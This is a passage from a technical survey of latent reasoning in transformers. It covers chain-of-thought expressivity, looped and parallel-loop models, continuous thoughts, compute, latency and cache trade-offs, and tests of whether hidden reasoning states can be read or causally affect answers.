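The standard yardstick is TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how this changes with the number of written steps:

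| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems solvable with about log *n* bits of memory |
| About *n* | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading of the input |
| About *n*² | Whether one node in a directed network can reach another |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

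Each number in the model may use about log(*n* + *t*) bits, where *t* is the number of written steps. That is just enough to store a position in the text. The constructions also assume idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation.

### What a few loops add

Suppose we have a list of eight shuffles of five cards and want the final order. Applying them one at a time takes eight steps. If we instead combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, the eight shuffles become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. With this method, a list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten rounds.

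Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer can work this way. It runs a block of eight layers log₂ *n* times, rounded up, then nine final layers. The same weights work for inputs of any length.

A similar method finds paths in a network. Let *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) be true if node *i* can reach node *j* in at most 2ˡ links. Then

*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if some node *k* has both *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*)

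so each loop doubles the length of path that the model can detect. The construction needs only two layers per loop and 18 others, but it also needs *n*³ padding tokens, one for every combination of *i*, *k* and *j*.

A model that writes about log *n* steps can still solve only problems in TC⁰, because there are only polynomially many different chains of that length and a shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel.

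An ordinary model can also use this method, with separate layers in place of the loops. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for networks of 128 nodes, and 80 layers for networks of 2.1 billion nodes, a size they call practically unbounded. However, 128 nodes need about 2 million padding tokens and 2.1 billion nodes need about 10²⁸, so the method is less practical than the layer counts suggest.

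They also trained ordinary transformers to track long series of shuffles. For the best training runs at each depth, the number of layers needed for 95% accuracy followed

layers = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8

so doubling the length took about five more layers. Doubling the model's width instead added only about seven shuffles. Here, what the models learned came close to what the theory says is possible.

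Unless a widely held conjecture is false, a logarithmic number of loops isn't enough for problems such as solving systems of linear equations, which a polynomial number of written steps can handle. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that, with enough padding, (log *n*)ᵈ loops solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class for circuits of depth (log *n*)ᵈ. But according to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), padded models whose numbers have a fixed number of bits match only circuits without majority gates.

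### Imitating a written chain with loops

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that a looped model can reproduce *m* written steps in *m* loops. The model receives the question followed by *m* dummy tokens and fills in one more position on each loop. Attention fetches the previous position's output, and the feed-forward network chooses the next word and looks up its embedding.

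The marble solution from the section on distillation has 15 tokens, so the looped model would fill 15 dummy positions over 15 loops. It needs a few more layers than the original model and somewhat longer vectors. The extra vector length grows with log(*n* + *m*). The proof assumes that the written chain always uses the most likely token. The proof shows that loops can do anything such a chain can, but this construction saves no steps.

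The accompanying experiments test whether repeated layers can replace distinct ones. In the hop task, the model repeatedly finds an earlier copy of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In the arithmetic task, it solves linked equations modulo 7.

| Model | Adding 32 numbers | 32 hops | Linked equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, run once | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% |
| One layer, looped | 99.6% (12 loops) | 99.5% (6 loops) | 73.2% (8 loops) |
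| Distinct layers | 100.0% (12 layers) | 99.6% (6 layers) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The full model had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The last column covers simple tasks such as finding *c* when *a* = 1 and *c* = *a*.

| Layers × loops | Perplexity | Recalling facts | Questions about a passage | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning |
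|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

A model that runs 12 layers twice does better than one with 24 distinct layers on both kinds of reasoning, although it predicts text less well and recalls fewer facts. Even a model that runs four layers six times does better than the 24-layer model on the simple reasoning tasks.

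Another experiment suggests that this advantage doesn't come from fewer parameters. The researchers trained a model with 24 distinct layers and added a penalty that made successive blocks of four layers nearly alike. It scored 36.4% on word problems and 57.2% on simple reasoning, without worsening perplexity or factual recall.

### A whole search frontier in one vector

A continuous thought can represent several possibilities at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how this could work for reachability, where the model must decide which of two candidate nodes a starting node can reach. They construct a two-layer transformer whose thought after *c* steps is

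*t*_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) Σ *u*ᵥ

where *V*_c is the set of nodes within *c* links of the start, |*V*_c| is the number of nodes in it, and the sum adds the embedding *u*ᵥ of every node in the set.

Take six nodes with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. The start is A and the candidates are E and F.

| Thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.577 |
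| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.447 |

The first layer copies the two ends of each link onto a marker token for that link. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that begins at a node it already contains. Thought 1 therefore picks up A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, but not F→D, and adds B, C, D and E. This gives B and C too much weight, so the feed-forward network, after removing small amounts of noise, makes the remaining weights equal. The model answers E because E has a weight of 0.447 in the final thought and F has none.

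A written search that follows one path at a time might go from A to B to D, reach a dead end, return to A and then go through C to E. If it tried C first, it would need only two steps, like the hidden search. The hidden search doesn't have to choose which path to try first, so the number of thoughts it needs depends only on the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes.

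Written search can also follow more than one path. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a written procedure that keeps a list of nodes to visit and takes at most about *n*² steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a written breadth-first search, which visits the nearest nodes first. Its length in tokens grows with the number of links times the logarithm of the number of nodes. Transformers trained with chains of that length had perfect accuracy on networks of up to 35 nodes. Nobody has proved how short a written search can be in general, a question Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave open.

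The construction by Zhu, Hao and colleagues needs a separate perpendicular direction for every token in the vocabulary. Ouro cannot meet this requirement because it has 24 times as many tokens as numbers in each embedding. Zhu, Hao and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular vectors could fit into a smaller space. A blend of possibilities also suits search better than arithmetic. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* proves that a model that stays uncertain explores well but accumulates errors in calculation, and that the reverse is true of a model that commits firmly.

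In experiments on ProsQA problems that need three or four steps, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts was almost always right. With written chains, a two-layer model solved about 75% of the problems and a twelve-layer model solved 83%. Guessing would solve 50%. High accuracy alone doesn't show that the trained model uses superposition.

Looping can take even fewer steps than continuous thoughts. On a line of 1,000 nodes, continuous thoughts would take 999 steps, while a looped model that doubles the path length on each loop would take ten. Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, prove a similar result for one looped layer that combines links stored in its weights with links given in the prompt. They caution that a logarithmic number of loops does not mean a logarithmic amount of work.

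### Parallel work and random sampling

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a calculation as a network of operations. A written chain can carry it out in a number of steps proportional to the number of operations. Loops or continuous thoughts need a number of steps proportional only to the network's depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations where each depends on the one before. Combining the eight shuffles in pairs, for example, takes seven operations but has a depth of three. The marble problem has three operations and a depth of three, so hidden steps don't reduce the number of steps it needs.

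For larger problems, they prove that (log *n*)ᵏ hidden steps solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If those two classes differ, as theorists generally expect, hidden steps can solve strictly more problems. The proof allows a different model for each input length, with vectors whose size grows polynomially with the input. This gives the hidden method a lot of room to work in parallel, whereas a real model's vectors have a fixed size.

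Xu and Sato also trained looped models and models that write their steps. In the edit-distance task, a model must find the lowest cost of turning one string into another.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 group elements | 0.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reachability among 32 nodes | 95.8% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
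| Edit distance | 72.9% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The looped models needed far fewer rounds, but with 64 steps the written chains matched or beat them on three of the four tasks.

Written chains may work better when the model has to estimate a number too large to count exactly, such as how many settings of 50 switches satisfy a set of conditions. Because the model samples the words in a written chain, it can generate random settings, check them and estimate the total from the results. In Xu and Sato's model of latent reasoning, everything between one output word and the next is deterministic, so no random samples can be drawn there. They prove that written chains can approximate some counts that this kind of latent reasoning can't with any polynomial number of steps. This doesn't contradict Saunshi and colleagues, whose proof covers only chains without random sampling.

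The result assumes that some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one. This is much more doubtful than the assumption behind the advantage for hidden steps, because many complexity theorists expect that efficient randomised algorithms can always be replaced by efficient deterministic ones. If they are right, the advantage for written chains of thought disappears. The theorem also doesn't cover latent methods that add randomness, such as Huginn's random starting state or the noisy soft tokens used in reinforcement learning.

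In a related experiment, the models had to produce random valid colourings of a network, with every colouring equally likely. The model with a written chain of thought came closer to this, while the looped model repeatedly produced colourings from a smaller set.

### What training can find

In *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), Zhu, Hao and colleagues ask whether gradient descent would find their construction. The training examples show only one correct path, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep several. Their analysis follows a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start from nodes it already contains. During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

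*d* − *F*(μ)

Here *d* is the number of links from those nodes to the next node on the correct path. *F*(μ) is the average number of such links to a node, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each node.

When μ is near zero, the links have almost no effect on which node the model favours. When μ is very large, the model puts nearly all its weight on the node with the most incoming links, because softmax turns larger score gaps into much larger ratios. Scores of 2 and 1 favour the first node by about 2.7 to 1, while scores of 20 and 10 favour it by about 22,000 to 1. μ grows without limit if the correct node has the most incoming links, but it levels off at a finite value if another node has more, so the model can then spread its weight over several nodes.

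The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the links correctly, that earlier thoughts are already superpositions, and that attention has a simplified linear form. In an experiment with a standard two-layer model, the attention gap used to estimate μ rose and then levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, as predicted. The model reached 96.2% accuracy.

Other proofs support training in stages. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* proves that training directly on latent thoughts fails, which fits Coconut's poor results without its curriculum. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies parity, the task of telling whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Gradient methods have great difficulty learning this from answers alone. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn it with written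 steps and then keep that ability through a form of stepwise internalisation. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends this kind of proof to transformers with several layers, which are learned one after another.

Even a model that seems to have learned the right procedure may fail on longer problems. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a looped model trained on paths of one to five links was perfect on paths of up to eight links when given enough loops, but did no better than chance on paths of ten. A model that had learned to extend the search by one link per loop should have been able to solve those too.

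Xu and Sato prove that looped models and continuous thoughts have the same computational power. In their experiments, they used only looped models to represent latent reasoning because these were easier to train than Coconut, the continuous-thought method.

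## Compute, latency and memory compared with written reasoning

Latent reasoning can reduce the number of words a model writes, but every continuous thought or loop still takes computation, time and memory. A method can reduce one of these while increasing another.

### Counting operations

For each token, a model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about

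2*N* operations per token

to read or write text. Training takes about 6*N*, because tracing the error back costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. If only some of the layers repeat, the cost of reading or writing a token becomes

2(*N*(once) + *r* *N*(loop))

where *N*(once) counts the parameters that run once, *N*(loop) counts the ones that repeat, and *r* is the loop count. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use these rules to compare looped and ordinary models.

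A model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 billion operations per token. Suppose it writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token answer. The table compares this with six continuous thoughts and with running the whole stack four times. Operations are in trillions.

| Method | Runs through the layers | Operations, ignoring the prompt | Operations with a 500-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 220 | 1.32 | 4.32 |
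| Six continuous thoughts | 26 | 0.16 | 3.16 |
| Four loops, answer only | 80 | 0.48 | 12.48 |
| Four loops and a written chain | 880 | 5.28 | 17.28 |

The prompt reverses the result for looping. A looped model has to run its loops on every token it reads as well as every token it writes, so reading 500 tokens costs 12 trillion operations instead of 3 trillion. If the prompt has *P* tokens, the written reasoning *R* and the answer *A*, a looped model that only writes the answer saves operations when

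*R* > (*r* − 1)(*P* + *A*)

With four loops per token and a 20-token answer, looping takes less compute than writing 200 reasoning tokens only if the prompt is shorter than 47 tokens. The marble problem is short enough, but a page of text isn't. Continuous thoughts don't have this limit because the model processes the prompt only once.

The 2*N* rule leaves out attention, the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For an ordinary model with 1.1 billion parameters, Schwethelm and colleagues calculate 3.1 billion operations per token after 4,000 tokens of context and 5.3 billion after 16,000. Running the middle block eight times raises these figures to 20 and 34 billion. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) notes that two passes double the attention work of reading a prompt. This is a particular problem for agents on a laptop, which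 read long prompts and share memory with everything else on the machine.

### Why speed doesn't follow operations

Each written token needs the one before it, and so does each continuous thought and each loop. More hardware doesn't remove this wait.

The time each step takes often depends more on memory traffic than on arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, the 3-billion-parameter model takes up 6 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every run through the layers. An idealised chip that reads 3 terabytes and performs 600 trillion operations each second would need 2 milliseconds to read the weights and only 0.01 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

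Unlike generated tokens, the tokens of a prompt go through the layers together and share each read of the weights. For a 500-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 5 milliseconds, or 20 with four loops. The written chain in the table then takes 5 + 220×2 = 445 milliseconds in total, and the looped model that writes only the answer takes 20 + 80×2 = 180. The looped model is more than twice as fast, although it does almost three times as many operations.

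On a busy server, many conversations share each reading of the weights. When the chip handles 200 at once, the arithmetic for all of them also takes 2 milliseconds. With more than 200, the number of operations determines the speed, and the looped model becomes the slower one.

LOTUS, the method from Fan and colleagues, is an extreme case. Its six loops over 150 hidden positions take about 30 times the arithmetic of the written chain they replace, but only the loops themselves have to run one after another.

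Adapting the number of loops to each token also reduces operations more than it reduces running time. A server processes many tokens together, and tokens that finish after two loops may have to wait for one that needs four. Schwethelm and colleagues note that real speedups need special scheduling, such as continuous depth batching, which lets a server group tokens at different loops.

### Running loops in parallel

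Loops at the same position must run one after another, but loops at different positions can overlap. A parallel sampler overlaps them by guessing the next token from an unfinished state, starting work on the next position, and revising the guess as more loops finish. The chip then processes several positions each time it reads the weights. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, so the approach makes most sense when the chip has spare computing capacity.

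The Parallel Loop Transformer, which ByteDance researchers introduced in *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), avoids guessing by changing what each loop receives. From the second loop onwards, loop *l* at position *n* starts from

*u*ₙ⁽ˡ⁾ = *e*ₙ + *h*ₙ₋₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

where *e*ₙ is the current token's embedding and *h*ₙ₋₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the previous loop's result for the token before. Those earlier results already exist when the model reaches position *n*, so all the loops there can run side by side.

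The drawback of this change is that the newest token goes through the layers only once before the model predicts the next one. With three loops, only information from two or more positions back can have gone through the layers three times. Because the state moves to the next position and the next loop at the same time, this design combines recurrence across positions with recurrence across depth.

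The ByteDance researchers tested the parts of the design one at a time. Their mixture-of-experts model uses 680 million of its 13 billion parameters for each token. Accuracy is averaged over ten tests, and the times are for generating one token after a 5,000-token prompt.

| Version | Accuracy | Time, 4 sequences | Time, 64 sequences | Cache, 4 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 34.7% | 4.8 ms | 10.9 ms | 280 MB |
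| Two ordinary loops | 39.7% | 9.4 ms | 21.4 ms | 560 MB |
| Two parallel loops | 39.6% | 5.9 ms | 16.4 ms | 560 MB |
| The same, with one shared cache | 36.2% | 4.8 ms | 11.1 ms | 280 MB |
| The same, with a shared cache and a local window | 39.7% | 4.9 ms | 11.3 ms | 284 MB |

Ordinary looping doubled the time per token. Running the loops in parallel removed most of the delay with 4 sequences but only about half of it with 64, because the chip still had to read two caches for every sequence. Sharing the first loop's cache removed the need to read a second one but lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Letting the second loop also keep its own entries for the last 64 tokens recovered the lost accuracy. A third loop raised accuracy to 40.8% and took 5.0 milliseconds per token with 4 sequences.

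In later experiments at Meta, *How to Loop Your Transformer* found that the original design didn't consistently keep the gains of ordinary looping and could get worse as loops were added. Normalising the current embedding and the neighbour's state separately before combining them restored the gains.

*LoopCoder-v2* describes a much larger test of 7-billion-parameter coding models with one to four parallel loops, each model trained from scratch on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real problems in software projects, the model with one loop scored 43.0%, the one with two loops 64.4% and the one with three loops 27.6%.

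The developers explain the drop as a trade-off. In every added loop, each token receives its neighbour's state instead of its own. This mismatch, measured as the average distance between the states of adjacent tokens, hardly changes from loop to loop, while the useful change that each loop makes to the state shrinks after the second. The explanation fits the scores but isn't proven. ByteDance's three-loop model did better than its two-loop model, and Meta's modification suggests that how the two inputs are combined matters a great deal. The two-loop model also used about twice as much training computation as the model without loops, so its 21-point lead doesn't show that looping was the best use of the extra computation.

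### A cache for every loop

Looping saves memory on weights but normally not on the key-value cache. The same layer produces different keys and values on each loop, so the model stores a separate set for each. The cache for one token takes

2 × layers × loops × heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, works this out for the larger Ouro model. Its 48 layers run four times and need 192 layers of cache. With 16 heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, each token takes 1.5 MiB. After about 3,300 tokens, the cache is as large as the model's weights.

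Each token of written reasoning also adds one cache entry per layer. A looped model that writes only its answer therefore saves cache under the same condition that it saves operations. With the 500-token prompt, the looped model needs as much cache as 2,080 ordinary tokens, compared with 720 for the written chain.

A larger cache also reduces the number of conversations an accelerator can hold at once. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that an accelerator with 80 GB of memory can hold 105 conversations of 4,000 tokens with their ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model, but only 16 if the model runs its middle block eight times.

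Developers have tried to share one cache among the loops. Raschka reports that Ouro needs all four caches while it reads the prompt but can write with only the last loop's cache, which cuts memory by a factor of four with little loss. The released code doesn't do this by default. Sharing also halved Nanbeige's cache, but *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that it consistently reduced the gains from looping, so the developers kept both caches.

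Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*, got the opposite result by designing the model around sharing from the start. Only the first loop writes a full cache. Later loops read it together with their own entries for the last 64 tokens. With *L* layers, *r* loops and *T* tokens of text, the number of cache entries falls from

*L* × *r* × *T*

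to

*L* × (*T* + 64(*r* − 1))

This is 4.7 times smaller for five loops and 4,096 tokens. The table shows their largest models, which have 1 billion parameters. The last two columns are relative to the ordinary model.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy | Cache | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.35 | 62.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Five loops, separate caches | 11.39 | 63.4% | 5.00 | 4.81 |
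| Five loops, shared cache | 10.32 | 68.2% | 1.06 | 4.83 |

Monea and colleagues attribute part of the gain to training. Every later loop reads the first loop's cache, so the error signal can reach the first loop without passing through the loops in between. When they blocked this route but kept the shared cache, the model lost some quality and stability. Part of the gain may also reflect a weak baseline, since a model with five loops and separate caches predicted text no better than one without loops. They tried other ways of stabilising that baseline, but none made it perform as well as the shared-cache model.

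These models trained on at most 50 billion tokens, compared with Nanbeige's 28 trillion, so the benefit may not carry over to that scale. The design also does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, which is still almost five times the ordinary model's.

*LoopKV* (2026) reduces memory traffic in a trained model without retraining it. It compresses the cache and sets the precision for reading each stored value separately for each loop, because the loops don't all attend to the same tokens. In the smaller Ouro, the tokens that matter most in loops three and four overlap by only 83%. Setting precision per loop cuts cache reads by 13–14%, on top of the savings from compression.

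### Loops and written reasoning at equal compute

A model that writes its reasoning can use extra computation to run more loops per token or to write more tokens. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by training ordinary and looped versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same written solutions. It measures their accuracy on three years of the AIME competition, with answers cut off at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

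Each doubling of computation raised accuracy by 1.79 points for the ordinary model and by 2.12 to 2.27 points for versions that looped like Ouro or Huginn. But the looped versions started so far behind that they remained less accurate at every amount of computation that allowed a comparison, so writing more tokens was the better use of computation in this test.

In the Ouro-style version, the second loop didn't help most tokens. It changed the prediction loss by no more than 0.001 for 52% of them and increased it by more than that for another 22%. You et al. therefore trained a small network to predict, after each loop, whether another would help. With a maximum of two loops, this adaptive version needed only 21% more operations per token than the ordinary model, averaged over ten tests. When they extended the token limit to 32,000, the adaptive version beat the ordinary model's best AIME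 score by about 3.4 points for the same computation.

All these models learned to loop after pretraining, which probably puts looping at a disadvantage. They are also small, and all averaged below 20% on AIME. Still, the comparison shows that loops can complement long written reasoning if the model uses them selectively.

### What a repeated layer is worth

Pretraining raises a similar question, because a developer could spend the computation for extra loops on more layers or more text instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the larger Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

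Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much repetition is worth by keeping the effective depth at 20 layers. Every looped model has two opening layers, two closing layers and 16 layer applications in between. Those 16 come from eight distinct layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. The operations per token stay nearly the same, but the looped models have only 61%, 41% or 31% as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same width. After 116 training runs at six compute budgets, they fitted the loss as

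*L* = *E* + *A*(*N*(once) + *r*^φ *N*(loop))^−α + *BD*^−β

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures the value of repetition. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks. If φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

The fitted exponent φ was 0.46 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53), so a block that runs four times is worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, distinct blocks but uses as much compute as four. By this measure, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. The looped models predicted text less well than ordinary ones at every compute budget, and the gap remained in a test with about 20 times the largest budget.

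φ depends on how the model is designed and trained. Backpropagating the error through only the last half of the loops, a common way to save training compute, lowered φ to 0.38. The loss still improved because the saved compute allowed training on more text. Carrying two parallel copies of the state between loops and letting the model mix them raised φ to 0.65. With that change, a model with two loops matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets.

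The Meta experiments gave a similar result for typical amounts of training. At about the same training compute, a model with twice as many distinct layers had a lower loss than looped models, even when each loop had its own small adapters. Looping did better when the model size was fixed and the model had already seen a lot of text. Two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given loss with fewer operations than ordinary models trained on 160, because by then the ordinary models were gaining little from more text.

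Gao and colleagues compared models given equal training time instead of equal numbers of operations. Their reference was a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers and 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Loopie, their looped model, has 27 somewhat wider layers and 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. It runs each layer twice in a row before moving to the next. Storing fewer layers' intermediate results freed enough memory to process twice as many sequences at a time on each chip, which made training more efficient. Training Loopie could therefore use about 1.42 times as many operations in the same time.

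Over 800 billion training tokens, Loopie trailed the reference model until about 600 billion and then stayed ahead. Looped models at four smaller sizes also beat their references. These advantages depend partly on hardware, since a developer whose ordinary model already uses the chips efficiently would gain less from the freed memory.

*SMELT* (2026) controls for more variables, matching its looped models to ordinary ones on operations per token, total parameters and cache size, usually to within 4%. This again relies on mixture-of-experts models, where developers can add experts without increasing the computation per token. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs its middle six layers twice, which makes 18 layer applications. To offset the extra computation, the researchers cut the width to 1,056, then raised the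 number of experts to 288 to replace the lost parameters.

In a small test with everything matched except latency, two loops lowered the loss from 1.945 to 1.926. Three and four loops still beat the ordinary model but did worse than two, because each added loop forced the model to be narrower. The researchers then trained 16 pairs of models with up to 54 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the looped design reached the same loss with 6.8–10.0% less training compute, depending on how sparsely the model used its experts. At 10²¹ operations, it saved 14.7–18.0%. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8% to 28% for the 18% figure. Latency isn't matched because each token has to go through 18 layers in sequence in the looped design, instead of 12.

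The verdicts differ mainly because the studies hold different things equal:

| Study | Held equal | What the looped model had more or less of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Operations, cache | Fewer parameters | Looping loses |
| *LoopCoder-v2* | Parameters, training text | More operations | Two loops win, three lose |
| Gao and colleagues | Training time, training text | Fewer parameters, more operations | Two loops win |
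| *SMELT* | Operations, parameters, cache | More layers in sequence, smaller width | Two loops win |

Running a layer a second time helps, but less than adding a new layer. In an ordinary dense model, parameters and operations rise together, so a developer who adds loops at fixed compute has to give up parameters and the facts they could store. In a mixture-of-experts model, extra experts can replace those parameters with little extra compute, which probably explains most of the difference between *SMELT*'s results and the iso-depth law. *SMELT* also cites a study by Lee and colleagues that used mixture-of-experts models but didn't restore the lost parameters, and looping performed worse there too.

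These results mostly measure how well models predict text and answer general questions. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, so we can't tell from their law whether looping is an efficient use of compute for reasoning.

### Flaws in the reported savings

Many of the savings reported for continuous thoughts come from school arithmetic problems, where the written solutions are only about 25 tokens long. The choice of baseline can affect the reported savings more than the choice of method. For example, CODI's compression ratio more than doubles when the written solutions are full sentences instead of equations, although CODI uses six continuous thoughts in both cases.

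Replacing a short chain also saves little computation. With 25 reasoning tokens instead of 200, the 3-billion-parameter model in the first example would need 3.27 trillion operations including the prompt, and replacing those tokens with six continuous thoughts would reduce this by less than 4%. Replacing a long chain can save much more, but continuous thoughts have lost the most accuracy on long chains, as CODI did on competition problems.

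Many comparisons also don't hold accuracy equal. On GSM8K, Coconut's reasoning was shorter than the written chain but less accurate. Written reasoning can be shortened too, so a fair test would cut the written chain until its accuracy matched Coconut's and then compare the resources each uses. The evidence for Abstract Chain-of-Thought is stronger, since it nearly matched written reasoning on MATH-500 with far fewer tokens.

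Reported savings usually leave out training. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, at 6*N* operations per token, takes 1.8 × 10²² operations without loops and 7.2 × 10²² with four. If the looped model then saves 0.84 trillion operations per question, as in the first table without the prompt, it has to answer about 64 billion questions to recover the difference. It never recovers the difference with prompts longer than 47 tokens, because the extra operations needed to process the prompt exceed the saving.

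Two models that take similar amounts of computation to run can take different amounts to train. Marchenko and colleagues compared their four-loop model with an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model that takes as much computation to run as three loops. The looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

Timings with only a few sequences favour methods that do more arithmetic in fewer steps. ByteDance's largest test of parallel loops ran 64 sequences at once, and the second loop still added almost no time. On the idealised chip described earlier, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model can serve about 200 conversations at once before arithmetic slows it down, but only about 100 with two parallel loops.

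## Whether hidden reasoning steps can be read

Researchers can often read correct intermediate results from a model's hidden states. But the model's answer may not depend on those results, so researchers need a separate test of whether the model uses them.

The simplest test of whether a hidden state contains a piece of information is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a state that would not normally become a word and lists the most likely tokens. If 7 ranks near the top for Coconut's first thought on the marble problem, the 7 can be read from that thought. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on many labelled states to predict some property of the problem or the answer. Probes can find information that the output layer misses, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for.

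To test whether a model uses a hidden state, researchers change the state and check whether the answer changes. They may delete the state, replace it with one from another problem, or copy one between two related runs, which is called patching. Suppose one run has the original marble problem and another has six boxes instead of five. If copying a state from the first run into the second changes the second answer from 36 to 29, the state affects the answer. If the answer stays the same, the result is less clear, because the model may be able to reach it another way.

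### Coconut's claimed breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut solves ProsQA by breadth-first search, with each thought holding several possible next steps. The superposition proof shows that a transformer can in theory work this way, but not that the trained model does.

Hao and colleagues read a thought by ending the latent stretch early, making the model continue in words and looking at the probability of each concept it might name next. In the earlier six-node example, where A leads to B and C, the first thought would count as holding two paths if B and C both had substantial probability. The researchers saw probability spread over several nodes after early thoughts and then concentrate on nodes that lead to the target. The model also produced fewer nonexistent links when more thoughts replaced written steps. However, any language model spreads probability over several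 words when the next word is uncertain, so this pattern of probabilities alone is weak evidence of a parallel search.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* repeated the measurement with controls. The pause-token model, which lacks the feedback, showed the same pattern. A "mixed-stage" Coconut, which kept the feedback but drew examples from other training stages with probability 0.3, showed the reverse, as candidates lost probability at greater depth. The pattern therefore depends on the training stages and doesn't require feedback. In addition, most of the probability was on nodes that lead to the target, whereas a true search frontier would include dead ends.

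The same paper removed every thought at test time. The table gives accuracy with and without them.

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA, with / without | GSM8K, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |

Removing Coconut's latent thoughts does little harm on ProsQA, but on GSM8K it lowers accuracy to 7.7%. That is well below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer directly, so some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format. The mixed-stage model improves when its latent thoughts are removed, probably because its training kept some examples with the whole solution written out.

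Patching gave a similar result. The researchers scored each patch by

effect = 1 − *D*(patched)/*D*(corrupted)

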